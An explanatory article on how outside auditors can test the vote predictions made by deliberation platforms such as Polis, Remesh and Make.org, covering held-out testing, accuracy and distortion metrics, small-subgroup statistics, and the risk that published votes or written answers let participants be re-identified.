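# How auditors can check preference predictions on deliberation platforms without exposing participants' opinions

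## What do deliberation platforms predict about participants, and why would an outsider need their responses?

An online deliberation platform is a website where a large group of people write short opinions about a public question and vote on one another's. Governments, political movements and companies use these platforms to learn where a population agrees and where it disagrees. Nobody can vote on everything that thousands of others have written, so the software predicts how participants would vote on the statements they did not vote on, which researchers call preference inference. These predictions become part of the figures and summaries that officials read as public opinion. To audit the predictions, an outsider has to compare them with votes that participants actually cast. Those votes reveal political opinions, and a determined reader can often trace them back to a person.

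### What a participant does

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the open-source web application of the same name, which dates from 2012 and which Taiwan used to debate the regulation of Uber. A participant opens a link, reads a prompt and presses agree, disagree or pass on one short statement at a time. Participants can also add their own statements and leave whenever they like. The software picks the next statement by a weighted lottery, so the votes it collects are not a random sample of the votes participants could have cast. Some organisers include statements that serve as demographic questions. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, gives the example "I currently own a cat".

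On Remesh, a commercial platform, a moderator asks an open question, participants answer in their own words, and each then votes on a few of the others' answers, either by agreeing or disagreeing with one or by choosing the better of two. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a session has around ten such questions and takes 15 to 60 minutes, and the United Nations has run these sessions in its peacebuilding work since 2020. Make.org, which organisers in France have used with hundreds of thousands of people, collects proposals in answer to a single question and lets participants vote on them. One German consultation on Make.org, about taxation, also recorded participants' age, gender, living area and political leaning.

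### The vote matrix and its gaps

All three platforms produce a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. The invented example below is for a town's traffic plan, where +1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass.

| | A: Ban cars from Main Street | B: More parking | C: Night buses | D: Riverside trees | E: Lower speed limit | F: Wider roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
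| Participant 1 | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | |
| Participant 2 | +1 | | | +1 | | |
| Participant 3 | −1 | +1 | | | | |
| Participant 4 | | | −1 | | | +1 |
| Participant 5 | | +1 | | | 0 | +1 |

Eighteen of the thirty cells are empty, and real matrices are usually emptier. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) give the counts for fourteen consultations in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*. The matrix is about 12 percent full for a Polis conversation about Bowling Green, Kentucky, and about 2 percent full for a Remesh dialogue on the right to assemble. In a Make.org consultation on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals, which fills fewer than four cells in a thousand. The matrix for the German tax debate, which had only 25 proposals, is more than 60 percent full. Gelauff found the same pattern within Polis. The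 median participant answered 93 percent of the available statements where organisers kept the list short and 15 percent where they left it open, though the number of votes was similar.

Polis fills each missing vote with the statement's average vote. Statement A has two agrees and one disagree, so participants 4 and 5 would each get +0.33. The software then draws a two-dimensional map of the completed matrix using principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows differ most, and divides the map into two to five opinion groups. Someone who voted on few statements has a row made mostly of averages and would land near the middle. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each participant's distance from the centre by the square root of the number of statements divided by the number they voted on, so voting on 25 out of 100 doubles the distance. It leaves out most people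 with fewer than seven votes, which would remove everybody in the toy table.

Remesh uses a learned model. According to its customer help page, *Percent Agree*, the model gives every participant a score for every response, and the published percentage is the share of participants whose score is above zero, whether or not they voted. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes the model as a language model joined to a latent factor model, which represents each participant by a short list of numbers learned from their votes. In a version that Lequeu and colleagues write out, a language model turns statement *j* into a list of numbers *e<sub>j</sub>*, a learned matrix *W* converts that list into the same terms as participant *i*'s list *u<sub>i</sub>*, and the predicted chance of agreement is σ(*u<sub>i</sub>* · *W*<sup>T</sup>*e<sub>j</sub>*), where σ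 squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

In the toy table, participants 3 and 5 both want more parking, and participant 3 rejected the car ban. From this, such a model could predict that participant 5 rejects the ban too. It would probably predict the same for participant 4, who favours wider roads, as participant 5 does. Support for the ban is 67 percent among the votes cast and 40 percent once the predictions are included. Either figure could be closer to what the five people think, and there is no way to tell which from the table. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the more general concern that fitting latent factors may spread people along a polarised axis even when the votes contain no polarisation.

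*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements instead of relying on a fixed list. The model also predicts how each participant would rate those statements, based on what that person has already said. In a test on abortion policy, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, predicted a participant's rating of one statement from their written answers and their ratings of four others. Across 100 people and five statements each, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The method then uses the predictions to help choose five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the participants.

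### What a wrong prediction changes

On Remesh, a wrong prediction counts directly toward a published percentage and the percentage for each demographic segment. These errors may not cancel out. Lequeu and colleagues construct an example in which a model predicts 75 percent of the test votes correctly but lowers a popular proposal's approval figure from 80 percent to 40 percent.

On Polis the route is less direct. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the platform to draft principles for a language model's behaviour. A sample of 1,002 US adults cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and 275 statements survived moderation. Polis's method sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The team then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which is the estimated probability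 that a member of one group agrees multiplied by the same estimate for the other group. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723, and trained a model on the resulting principles. A statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed with would have scored 0.72, just below the cut-off.

Only votes that people cast enter that product, but the groups come from the map, which is built from the completed matrix. If a filled-in value puts participants in the wrong group, both probabilities change, and near the cut-off that is enough to add or remove a principle. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and their code, so an outsider can redo the calculation here.

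Predictions have the most influence when a platform uses them to choose a group's statement. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for finding common ground in small groups, writes several candidate statements and predicts how each member would rank them. It then uses the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). Members can comment on the winning statement, but they might have preferred one that lost, because the election used predicted rankings instead of their actual votes.

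Fish and colleagues tested their five statements on a fresh sample of 100 people, 84 of whom said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A follow-up under the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), applied its method to texts from 41 participants in a Bowling Green conversation on Polis. These participants could not be questioned, so the study used predictions from a second, more elaborate GPT-4o prompt in place of their true ratings. These predictions correlated rather weakly with the method's own, and without the participants' actual ratings one cannot tell which were closer. The paper also proves that if predicted ratings can be off by up to β, the guarantee that every large enough like-minded group gets a statement it rates highly weakens by 2β in the worst case, and that no algorithm working from the same predictions can give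 a stronger guarantee.

### Who holds the responses, and who wants what hidden

A prediction for an empty cell can't be checked directly, because there is no vote to compare it with. The workable test is to hide some recorded votes from the model and compare its predictions with them. Each hidden vote is called a held-out response. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the platform and holds its records, can run this test alone, but it then chooses which cells and groups to test and whether to share the result. This is the reason to involve an auditor, an outside party that checks the predictions and does not answer to the operator. *The world’s first collective dialogue system*, Remesh's page for prospective customers, mentions a yearly third-party audit, with penetration testing and a security certification, but these concern data security rather than the accuracy of predicted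 votes.

Remesh operates its own service, but anyone can install Polis, so a city that calls a consultation may also be the operator. A third party, called a custodian, may also hold the participants' data and decide who can run computations on it.

Each of these parties can have something to hide from the others. Participants may be happy for the town to know that it is split over parking but still want their own votes kept secret. Who they most want to hide their opinions from depends on the setting. Remesh, for example, also sells its platform for research on employees, and an employee who has criticised management has more to fear from the client who ordered the study than from an auditor. The operator may want to keep its model and prompts secret from competitors, and therefore from an auditor who might work for one. It has probably also promised participants confidentiality, which is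 a good reason to be careful with their responses but can also be used as an excuse to refuse an audit.

The auditor also needs to keep secret which responses it will use as the test. An operator that learns this in advance can tune the model to those responses, or submit the real votes as its predictions. A custodian would take the blame for a leak, so it may want to hide the raw responses from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the operator.

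### The records an audit needs

The table lists the minimum. Most of the complications in its last column come from Gelauff, who worked from the files that Polis lets organisers publish.

| Record | Use to the auditor | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, one per participant and statement | The thing under test | A completed matrix mixes real and predicted votes, so each cell needs a mark saying which it is |
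| Real responses, including held-out ones | The answer key | Polis enters an automatic "agree" for the author of a statement; its database codes agree as −1 and its export as +1 |
| Group attributes, such as age or opinion cluster | Subgroup error, the rate at which predictions are wrong for one group | Opinion clusters are themselves a product of the platform's calculations |
| Timestamps | Proof that the model had not seen the answer when it made the prediction | Polis exports give the time of each vote but not of each moderation decision |
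| Model and software version | Tying an error to the code that caused it | From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug made Polis ignore its own weights when choosing the next statement |

The automatic "agree" recorded for a statement's author may not match their view. Gelauff estimated authors' views from their earlier votes and found that in 18.5 percent of 6,980 usable cases, the author would probably have disagreed with the statement they had submitted. An auditor who treats the automatic entries as real answers would mark some correct predictions as errors.

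An auditor who has the complete votes may still be unable to rebuild the published result. Polis starts each new grouping from the previous one, and the export keeps only the last grouping. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes of 112 conversations, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70. To know which predictions shaped a report, an auditor therefore needs the intermediate states, which the operator has to save while the consultation is running.

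### Input privacy and output privacy

Protecting the responses during an audit involves two problems, and an arrangement can solve either one without solving the other. The first is input privacy, which means hiding the raw responses from whoever runs the computation. The second is output privacy, which means preventing anyone from using the published results to learn about one person.

If an auditor receives the whole vote matrix on a laptop and publishes only a single error rate for the country, readers learn almost nothing about any individual, but the auditor, or anyone who steals the laptop, can look up every participant's votes. If the auditor's program instead runs on the custodian's machine and returns only a table of error rates, the auditor sees no votes. The table can still reveal votes, however. If one row covers the two participants over 80 in a village and shows that the model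 was wrong about both of them on the car ban, anyone who knows that the model predicted "agree" for them can work out that both voted against the ban.

Audits of predictions are especially prone to this second kind of leak. When the only answers are agree and disagree, anyone who knows a prediction and learns that it was wrong can work out the real vote. The operator's staff have the predictions, and its clients may have them too. Error rates reveal the most in small groups, which are often the groups the auditor has come to examine.

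## How does an auditor test predictions against real responses?

An auditor with full access to the operator's records would hide some real votes from the model, have the model predict them, and count the mistakes, first for all participants and then for each group. Because no privacy protection limits the auditor's access, this test shows the most an audit can find. Even so, the recorded votes may differ from the missing ones, and small groups provide few votes to check.

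### Hiding votes from the model

The auditor should draw the hidden votes at random and without the operator's help. In their benchmark, Lequeu and colleagues used 70 percent of the votes to train each model, 15 percent to choose its settings and the last 15 percent to test it. Choosing settings requires separate votes because a modeller who tries many settings and keeps whichever does best on the test votes has in effect trained on them.

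The operator then retrains its model without the hidden votes and gives the auditor a prediction for each one. It can't use the model behind the published report, which was trained on every vote and could reproduce them. The auditor is therefore testing a close copy of the deployed model. The operator also has to redo any other calculation that used the hidden votes, this time without them. For example, if it sorted participants into opinion clusters using the complete votes, and the model takes a participant's cluster as an input, that input contains some information about the hidden votes.

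The ability being tested depends on what the auditor hides. Hiding scattered single votes tests whether the model can fill in missing votes, which is what it usually does on a platform. Hiding everything a participant said tests its predictions about newcomers, and hiding every vote on a statement tests its predictions about new statements. Good results on scattered votes don't reliably indicate good results on the other two tasks, where the model has less information.

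Comparing predictions with answers is simple when both are agree or disagree, but passes are harder to handle. Lequeu and colleagues discarded neutral votes to make the three platforms comparable. However, a pass is a real response, and an auditor who drops passes never checks the model's predictions about undecided people.

### Votes people cast and votes they never cast

Held-out votes come from the filled cells of the vote matrix, but the predictions that matter are for the empty cells, and a model's error rate can differ greatly between the two. Suppose 300 of 3,000 participants voted on a statement about parking, mostly drivers who stayed long enough to reach it, and 80 percent agreed. If the other 2,700 would have split evenly, a model that predicts "agree" for everybody would have an error rate of 20 percent in the audit but 50 percent on the empty cells.

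On Polis, which votes are missing depends on both the software's random selection of statements and people's decisions to leave. If the operator logs each statement's chance of appearing, the auditor can correct for the selection by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown statements. The auditor can't correct for departures this way because the logs don't record why people left.

A better test is to ask each participant a new question. Once the operator has fixed its predictions, the auditor randomly picks one statement that the participant has not voted on, and the platform shows it to them. Every statement without a vote from that participant then has the same chance of being tested, whatever the reason the vote is missing. Before the questions go out, the operator should publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the prediction file, so that nobody can change a prediction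 after seeing the answer. This approach also tests the predictions used in the report, without any retraining.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used new questions to test digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as a particular person. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the team compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins averaged 0.748, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. An auditor should therefore always report what a crude guess would have scored. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.2, and it was lower on political topics. Platform models can learn from other participants'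 votes on the same statement, which these twins could not do, so the study's design applies to deliberation platforms better than its scores do.

Some participants drop out before they can be asked new questions. The original dataset covered more than 2,000 people, and 1,784 took part in the new studies. An auditor who returns to an unpaid consultation weeks later would probably lose far more, and those who stayed would be the most engaged. Asking the extra question in the original session avoids most of that loss. People also contradict themselves. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the same twins were 72 percent accurate, which was 88 percent of people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers. This implies that people matched themselves only about 82 percent of the time. Some of a model's apparent error is therefore the participants' inconsistency, and an auditor can estimate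 how much by asking a few questions twice.

When software writes the statements, as in *Generative Social Choice*, there are no existing votes to hold out, so an auditor can test predictions only by asking participants new questions. Each answer adds another political opinion to the data that needs protection.

### Four ways to score the predictions

The simplest score is the share of correct predictions, but it can leave out a lot of information. The table below uses invented data for 100 held-out votes on the proposal to ban cars from Main Street.

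| Group | Real agrees predicted correctly | Real disagrees predicted correctly | Balanced accuracy | Real approval | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 (80 votes) | 68 of 72 | 4 of 8 | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| 65 and over (20 votes) | 6 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 54% | 40% | 70% |
| Everyone (100 votes) | 74 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 66% | 80% | 86% |

The model got 82 of the 100 votes right. Predicting "agree" every time would have got 80. Balanced accuracy removes the reward for siding with the majority by scoring agrees and disagrees separately and averaging the two:

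balanced accuracy = ½ × (*a*/*A* + *d*/*D*)

Here *A* is the number of real agrees and *a* is the number of those that the model predicted correctly, while *D* and *d* are the same counts for disagrees. The model in the table scores 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for always predicting "agree" or tossing a coin.

Worst-group balanced accuracy is the lowest value that any group gets:

worst-group balanced accuracy = min<sub>*g*</sub> (balanced accuracy in group *g*)

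In the table this is the 54 percent for people aged 65 and over, barely better than the coin.

The other two measures come from Lequeu and colleagues and concern the published figures. The approval-rate hit ratio is the share of statements whose approval rate, after the model has filled in the gaps, is still statistically believable given the votes people cast:

hit ratio = (1/*M*) × Σ<sub>*j*</sub> **1**[ *p̂<sub>j</sub>* lies in *CI<sub>j</sub>* ]

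*M* is the number of statements, and *p̂<sub>j</sub>* is the approval rate of statement *j* in the completed matrix. *CI<sub>j</sub>* is the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the cast votes using Wilson's method, which works well with small numbers of votes. The bracket equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If 80 of 100 voters agreed, the interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent, so an approval rate of 86 percent in the completed matrix would be a hit.

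That hit would conceal what happened to the older participants, most of whom opposed the ban and most of whom the model turned into supporters. Consensus distortion picks this up. For each statement it takes the group whose approval rate moved furthest:

*CD<sub>j</sub>* = max<sub>*g*</sub> | *p̂<sub>gj</sub>* − *p<sub>gj</sub>* |

*p̂<sub>gj</sub>* is group *g*'s predicted approval of statement *j*, and *p<sub>gj</sub>* is its real approval. The score for a consultation is the average over its statements. In the table, approval among the under-65s did not change and approval among older participants rose by 30 points, so the distortion is 30 points.

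A model can have this problem even if it is equally accurate for every group. Lequeu and colleagues imagine two groups with opposite views on two proposals, and a model that predicts 50 percent support for both proposals in both groups. The predictions are equally inaccurate for both groups, so comparing error rates would not reveal that the model has erased their disagreement.

The hit ratio can count a correct prediction as a miss, because its confidence interval treats the people who voted on a statement as a random sample of all participants. If people who never saw the statement like it less than those who voted, a model that predicts this correctly scores a miss. A low hit ratio therefore shows that the completed figures differ from the cast votes, but an auditor has to ask participants new questions to find out which is closer to what participants as a whole think.

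### Accuracy and distortion in fourteen consultations

Lequeu and colleagues used these measures to test models on the fourteen consultations from Polis, Remesh and Make.org. Two of the models use collaborative filtering, which infers a vote either from participants with similar voting records or from statements that attracted similar votes. A nearest-neighbour model copies the participant's own vote on the statement with the most similar text. Factorisation machines and STUMP, which Remesh uses, are both latent factor models, but only STUMP takes a statement's text into account. The benchmark also includes SBGCL, a neural network that treats votes as links in a graph, and Qwen3-8B, a small language model that reads a participant's votes and predicts the next one. Qwen3-8B ran on only three consultations, because the largest consultation would have needed 250 million predictions. It is not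 yet known how well a much stronger language model would do.

SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy, so an operator choosing on accuracy alone would have picked it, but it came fifth on the hit ratio and sixth on consensus distortion. The nearest-neighbour models were less accurate but did well on both. Collaborative filtering predicted individual votes well but had some of the worst distortion. Across all model-consultation pairs, balanced accuracy explained only 5 percent of the variation in the hit ratio (an R² of 0.05) and 13 percent of the variation in consensus distortion between political groups. It explained 14 percent of the variation in community stability, a measure of whether clusters of like-minded participants survive after the model fills in missing votes. These regressions pool very different consultations, so the link could be tighter within a single consultation.

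Predictions can be right about most votes and still misstate support for a proposal. For example, if five participants vote on four proposals, five wrong predictions among the 20 votes leave accuracy at 75 percent. If two of those errors turn agrees into disagrees on a proposal that four of the five people support, its predicted approval drops from 80 to 40 percent, the same fall as in the example by Lequeu and colleagues.

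No model had a hit ratio above 0.95 on any of the fourteen consultations. A perfect completion would score about 0.95 if voters were a random sample, because a 95 percent interval misses one time in twenty. The factorisation machine had the lowest average consensus distortion, 21.7 percentage points, which means that on an average statement it misstated some group's approval by that much.

Part of that 21.7 is probably noise. Only three of the consultations record personal attributes, and in the two from Remesh, a 15 percent test set leaves an average of fewer than one held-out vote per statement. If a group has only one held-out vote on a statement, its measured distortion can only be 0 or 100 points, and taking the largest value across groups tends to select extremes that arose by chance. Lequeu and colleagues exclude groups of fewer than 25 people and average only over eligible statements.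 This helps, but a group of 25 may still have cast very few test votes on any one statement. The German tax debate provides more reliable evidence, with about 97 held-out votes per proposal. The benchmark also doesn't cover groups of fewer than 25 people, which an auditor may most want to check.

More data would solve only part of the problem. When Lequeu and colleagues gave the models more votes per participant, balanced accuracy and consensus distortion improved, but the hit ratio barely changed.

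### Whose opinions the models get wrong

The most detailed comparison of accuracy between political groups comes from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between randomly paired policy proposals. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used 8,719 choices by 267 participants among 67 proposals. They trained six language models on half of the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices from each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 percent of the time, and three others about 70 percent. For the group comparisons, the team retrained the models on equal numbers from each group so that the liberal majority among the volunteers would not by itself create an accuracy gap.

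All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. Three of the six were slightly more accurate for younger participants, and the other three showed no clear difference by age. Some models were more accurate for men and others for women.

The reported p-values, all below 0.01 for politics and education, make these gaps look more certain than they are. The test half contains about 4,400 choices, so an accuracy of 77 percent has a margin of error of at least 1.2 points, but Gudiño and colleagues report 0.14 points. Resampling the data 100 times and treating the results as independent samples would give roughly that margin. This mistake makes the margin about ten times too small and the test statistics about ten times too large. The test statistics in *Large Language Models and Augmented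 Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a thesis that includes the same study, are consistent with this explanation. Dividing them by ten leaves a clear gap between liberals and conservatives in four of the six models and no clear gap by education or age in any. The study also differs from a deliberation platform because its models were not given a test participant's answers to other questions.

Accuracy is also unequal in studies from other settings, but the groups predicted worst differ. Peng and colleagues also found better predictions for people with more education, and for those with higher incomes. In their data, though, people with moderate politics were easier to predict, whereas in Brazil the models did better on liberals than on centrists. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins of the Pew Research Center's survey panel were especially error-prone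 for Republicans and Black adults. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will be least accurate for the same group in a different country or on a different topic.

Predictions can make differences between groups too small, too large or the wrong way round. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, withheld real answers from two US surveys and had eleven language models predict them from eight of the person's other answers and a demographic profile. The models missed 55 percent of the real differences between groups, mostly by making the groups look too alike. About one in nine of the differences they did predict pointed the wrong way. For example, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say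 so. Average accuracy did not identify the models that made such errors. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports instead that predicted differences between groups were too large and some predicted answers were nearly universal. The method may account for some of this contrast. Wang and colleagues scored the probability that a model gave to every option, while Smith's study for Pew drew one answer per person, which can turn a common view into a unanimous one. An auditor should therefore test predictions in the same form as the platform publishes them.

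Wang and colleagues also fitted an ordinary statistical model to other people's answers to the same question, and it missed only 19 percent of the differences. Platform models resemble this one when they fill gaps in a vote matrix, because they too learn from real votes on the statement. For a statement that nobody has voted on, the language models' results are a better guide to the errors an auditor should expect.

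If a platform's model takes demographic labels as an input, the auditor can use another test from the same study. Wang and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among respondents but left their earlier answers in place. In one of the surveys, the models reproduced 36 percent of the real group differences when the researchers grouped predictions by the profile in the prompt, and 12 percent when they grouped them by the respondents' real profiles. The models were relying largely on the labels and making little use of respondents' earlier answers.

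### A subgroup of 60

Sampling error limits what an audit can establish about a small group, even with full access. Suppose 3,000 participants in a consultation each answer one held-out question, and the model mispredicts 600 of the answers, an overall error rate of 20 percent. In a subgroup of 60 participants, it mispredicts 21 answers, or 35 percent.

The standard error of an error rate *p* measured on *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the subgroup this is √(0.35 × 0.65/60), or about 6 percentage points, and for all 3,000 participants it is 0.7 points. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the subgroup runs from 24 to 48 percent. If the subgroup's true error rate were the overall 20 percent, about one audit in 200 would find 21 or more errors. The auditor can be fairly confident that the model does worse on these 60 people, but can't tell whether its error rate for them is slightly higher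 or more than double.

This calculation assumes that all 3,000 participants are real people, and any noise added to protect privacy would increase the error beyond 6 points. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many people, which means 240 in the subgroup, or 12,000 in the consultation if the subgroup's share stays at 2 percent. Asking the same 60 people four questions each would help less, because the model is more likely to misjudge someone it has already misjudged once.

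### Searching for groups that nobody named

Those odds of one in 200 hold only if the auditor chose the subgroup before looking at the results. An auditor who checks 200 groups of this size should expect about one of them to look this bad by chance, even if the model treats them all alike.

Auditors still have good reason to search. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes how a model can look fair on every single attribute but fail badly on combinations of attributes. Suppose a model is wrong about all young women and older men but right about all older women and young men, and the four groups are the same size. Its error rate is 50 percent for women, men, young people and older people, so checking age and sex separately reveals no gap.

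The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide 3,000 participants into 1,024 groups of about three people each. Kearns and colleagues note that the data needed to measure all such groups at once to within ε grows only as *d*/ε², where *d* is the number of attributes. However, ε here is a share of the whole population. One percent of 3,000 participants is 30 people, which is half of the subgroup of 60, so a level of precision that is good enough for the whole consultation is useless for a group this small.

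The usual way to limit false alarms is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The Bonferroni correction, which Peng and colleagues applied to their 164 outcomes, divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. With a 5 percent limit and ten groups named in advance, 21 errors in a subgroup of 60 are just enough for the auditor to report a problem. With 200 groups, the auditor needs 25 errors, a rate of 42 percent. This stricter threshold causes auditors to miss more real problems. If the subgroup's true error rate is 35 percent, an auditor will detect the problem about five times in six when testing that group alone, but only about one time in six when testing it as one of 200. Restoring the original chance of detection would require a subgroup of roughly 150 people.

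Groups also overlap, so the same 21 errors may trigger alarms for people over 65, retired people and rural homeowners, and a reader could mistake one problem for three. The overlap also makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary, because the tests partly repeat each other. The auditor also has to limit what counts as a group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, if that set can be defined afterwards. They restrict the search to groups that a simple rule over known attributes can describe. Even with this restriction, they prove that finding the worst group can be computationally intractable, though ordinary machine-learning methods often find it in practice.

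A sound procedure is to search one set of responses for suspicious groups, then ask new, randomly chosen questions of the few groups that look worst. Because the second round tests only those groups, it needs only a mild correction for multiple testing. The auditor must also be able to reach the same 60 people again, so somebody has to keep a link between participants and their responses.

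## How easily can a participant be identified from their responses?

The simplest way to let outsiders audit a platform is to remove participants' names and publish every vote. Anyone can then check the predictions, but they may also be able to identify participants, especially those in small groups. Someone who knows a few of a participant's votes can often find that person's row in the data, and written answers can reveal who wrote them.

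### Publishing every vote without names

Polis lets organisers download each participant's votes. *Export*, a help page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, lists what the download contains. One file has a row for each participant, with a number in place of a name, the person's opinion group and all their votes. Another gives the time of every vote. A third has the text of each statement and its author's participant number, which is the same number used in the first file.

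Gelauff collected 271 conversations with 8,628,379 votes from public files like these and used them for the findings about authors' automatic votes and opinion groups. Gelauff also set aside two conversations because of doubts about the integrity of their votes.

The case for this kind of openness is strong. Any newspaper, opposition party or student can test a model on held-out votes for any group they choose, and the operator can't refuse them. Auditors who distrust one another can check each other's work, so nobody has to trust the operator, a custodian or a single chosen auditor.

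Elections provide some evidence that openness also changes behaviour. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2025) cites a field experiment from Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Researchers told some polling-station managers that their vote tallies would be photographed and made public, which substantially reduced manipulation of the counts. Consultations differ from polling stations, but an operator that expects strangers to recalculate its figures has a similar reason to be careful.

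Even when votes are published, an auditor can't check a private model such as Remesh's without its predictions, or ask participants new questions without the operator's help. The operator also can't take the votes back once people have copied the file, even if someone later finds a way to identify the participants.

### How a few known votes single out a row

Removing names protects a participant only if several rows in the voting data could be theirs. In a typical Polis conversation, someone who knows very few of a participant's votes can single out their row. The median conversation in Gelauff's main sample had 332 participants and 128 statements, and the median number of votes per participant was 32.5, about a quarter of the statements.

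Suppose that each participant votes on a random quarter of the statements, and that two people who vote on the same statement give the same answer half the time. The chance that another participant voted on a particular statement and gave the same answer as the target is then ¼ × ½, or one in eight. If a searcher knows *m* of the target's votes, the average number of other participants who match all of them is

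expected other matches = *N* × *q<sup>m</sup>*

where *N* is the number of other participants and *q* is the chance of matching one known vote. With 331 others and *q* = 1/8, one known vote leaves about 41 other candidates, two leave five, and four leave 0.08. Four known votes would therefore single out the target's row more than nine times in ten, and the searcher could then read the other 28 or so votes in it.

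The result depends heavily on what the searcher knows. The table shows, for three situations, the average number of other participants who would still match.

| What the searcher knows | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 12 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the target cast, where everyone voted on a quarter of the statements | 5 | 0.08 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Votes the target cast, where everyone voted on every statement | 83 | 21 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
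| The target's opinions but not which statements they voted on, where everyone voted on a quarter | 253 | 194 | 114 | 67 |

The first two rows show how much the gaps in a vote matrix help identify a participant. If everyone votes on every statement, a known vote rules out only the people who voted differently, but in a sparse matrix it also rules out everyone who never voted on that statement. The last row describes a colleague who knows the target's politics well but doesn't know which statements they voted on. Each known opinion eliminates only one candidate in eight, so identifying the target is much harder for this colleague than for someone who heard about the votes from the target.

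Real votes are less random than the table assumes. Political allies tend to vote alike and some statements reach far more people than others, so a searcher would usually need more known votes than the table suggests. But an unusual answer to a rarely seen statement can identify someone almost by itself. Larger conversations give participants little extra protection. The largest in Gelauff's collection had 33,547 participants, about a hundred times the median, but under the table's assumptions a searcher would need only two or three more known votes.

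In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) proved a more general version of this result and tested it on film ratings. Netflix had published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The study simulated a searcher who knew some of a subscriber's ratings. A searcher who knew eight ratings, and their dates to within 14 days, could single out 99 percent of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough for 68 percent of records. Without dates, the searcher could still single out 84 percent of subscribers from their ratings of eight films outside the 500 most rated, even if two of those ratings were wrong.

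In these simulations, the searcher's knowledge came from the records themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared Netflix records with the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users and found two very strong matches. From one of the matched Netflix records, they inferred the person's political orientation, which his public ratings had not revealed. They had no way to confirm either identity. Two matches among a few dozen people is also a much lower rate than the 99 percent in the simulations, because a searcher can identify the person behind a unique record only by comparing it with other information about them. People seldom post a list of their votes from a consultation, so identifying participants in bulk from votes alone should be harder than it was for film ratings. The greater danger is that a colleague, relative or neighbour who heard a participant talk about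 a few of their votes could identify them.

The Netflix results also show how much dates help to identify people, and Polis exports record the time of every vote. The median conversation in Gelauff's sample ran for 11 days, which works out at about 30 participants a day. Knowing which day someone took part therefore helps to identify them about as much as knowing one of their votes, and a social media post saying "just voted" could narrow the search to a few minutes. An audit needs only a mark showing whether each vote came before or after the model's prediction, so the operator could leave exact times out of the public file.

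### What written answers give away

Votes identify participants mainly to people who already know something about them, but written answers can also identify them to strangers, because the answers contain details that a stranger can look up.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. The company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. A language model with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Li confirmed the matches by comparing the publications with the interviews. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the scientist uniquely. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

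Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and to seek participants' consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson later made a similar point in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, adding that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual.

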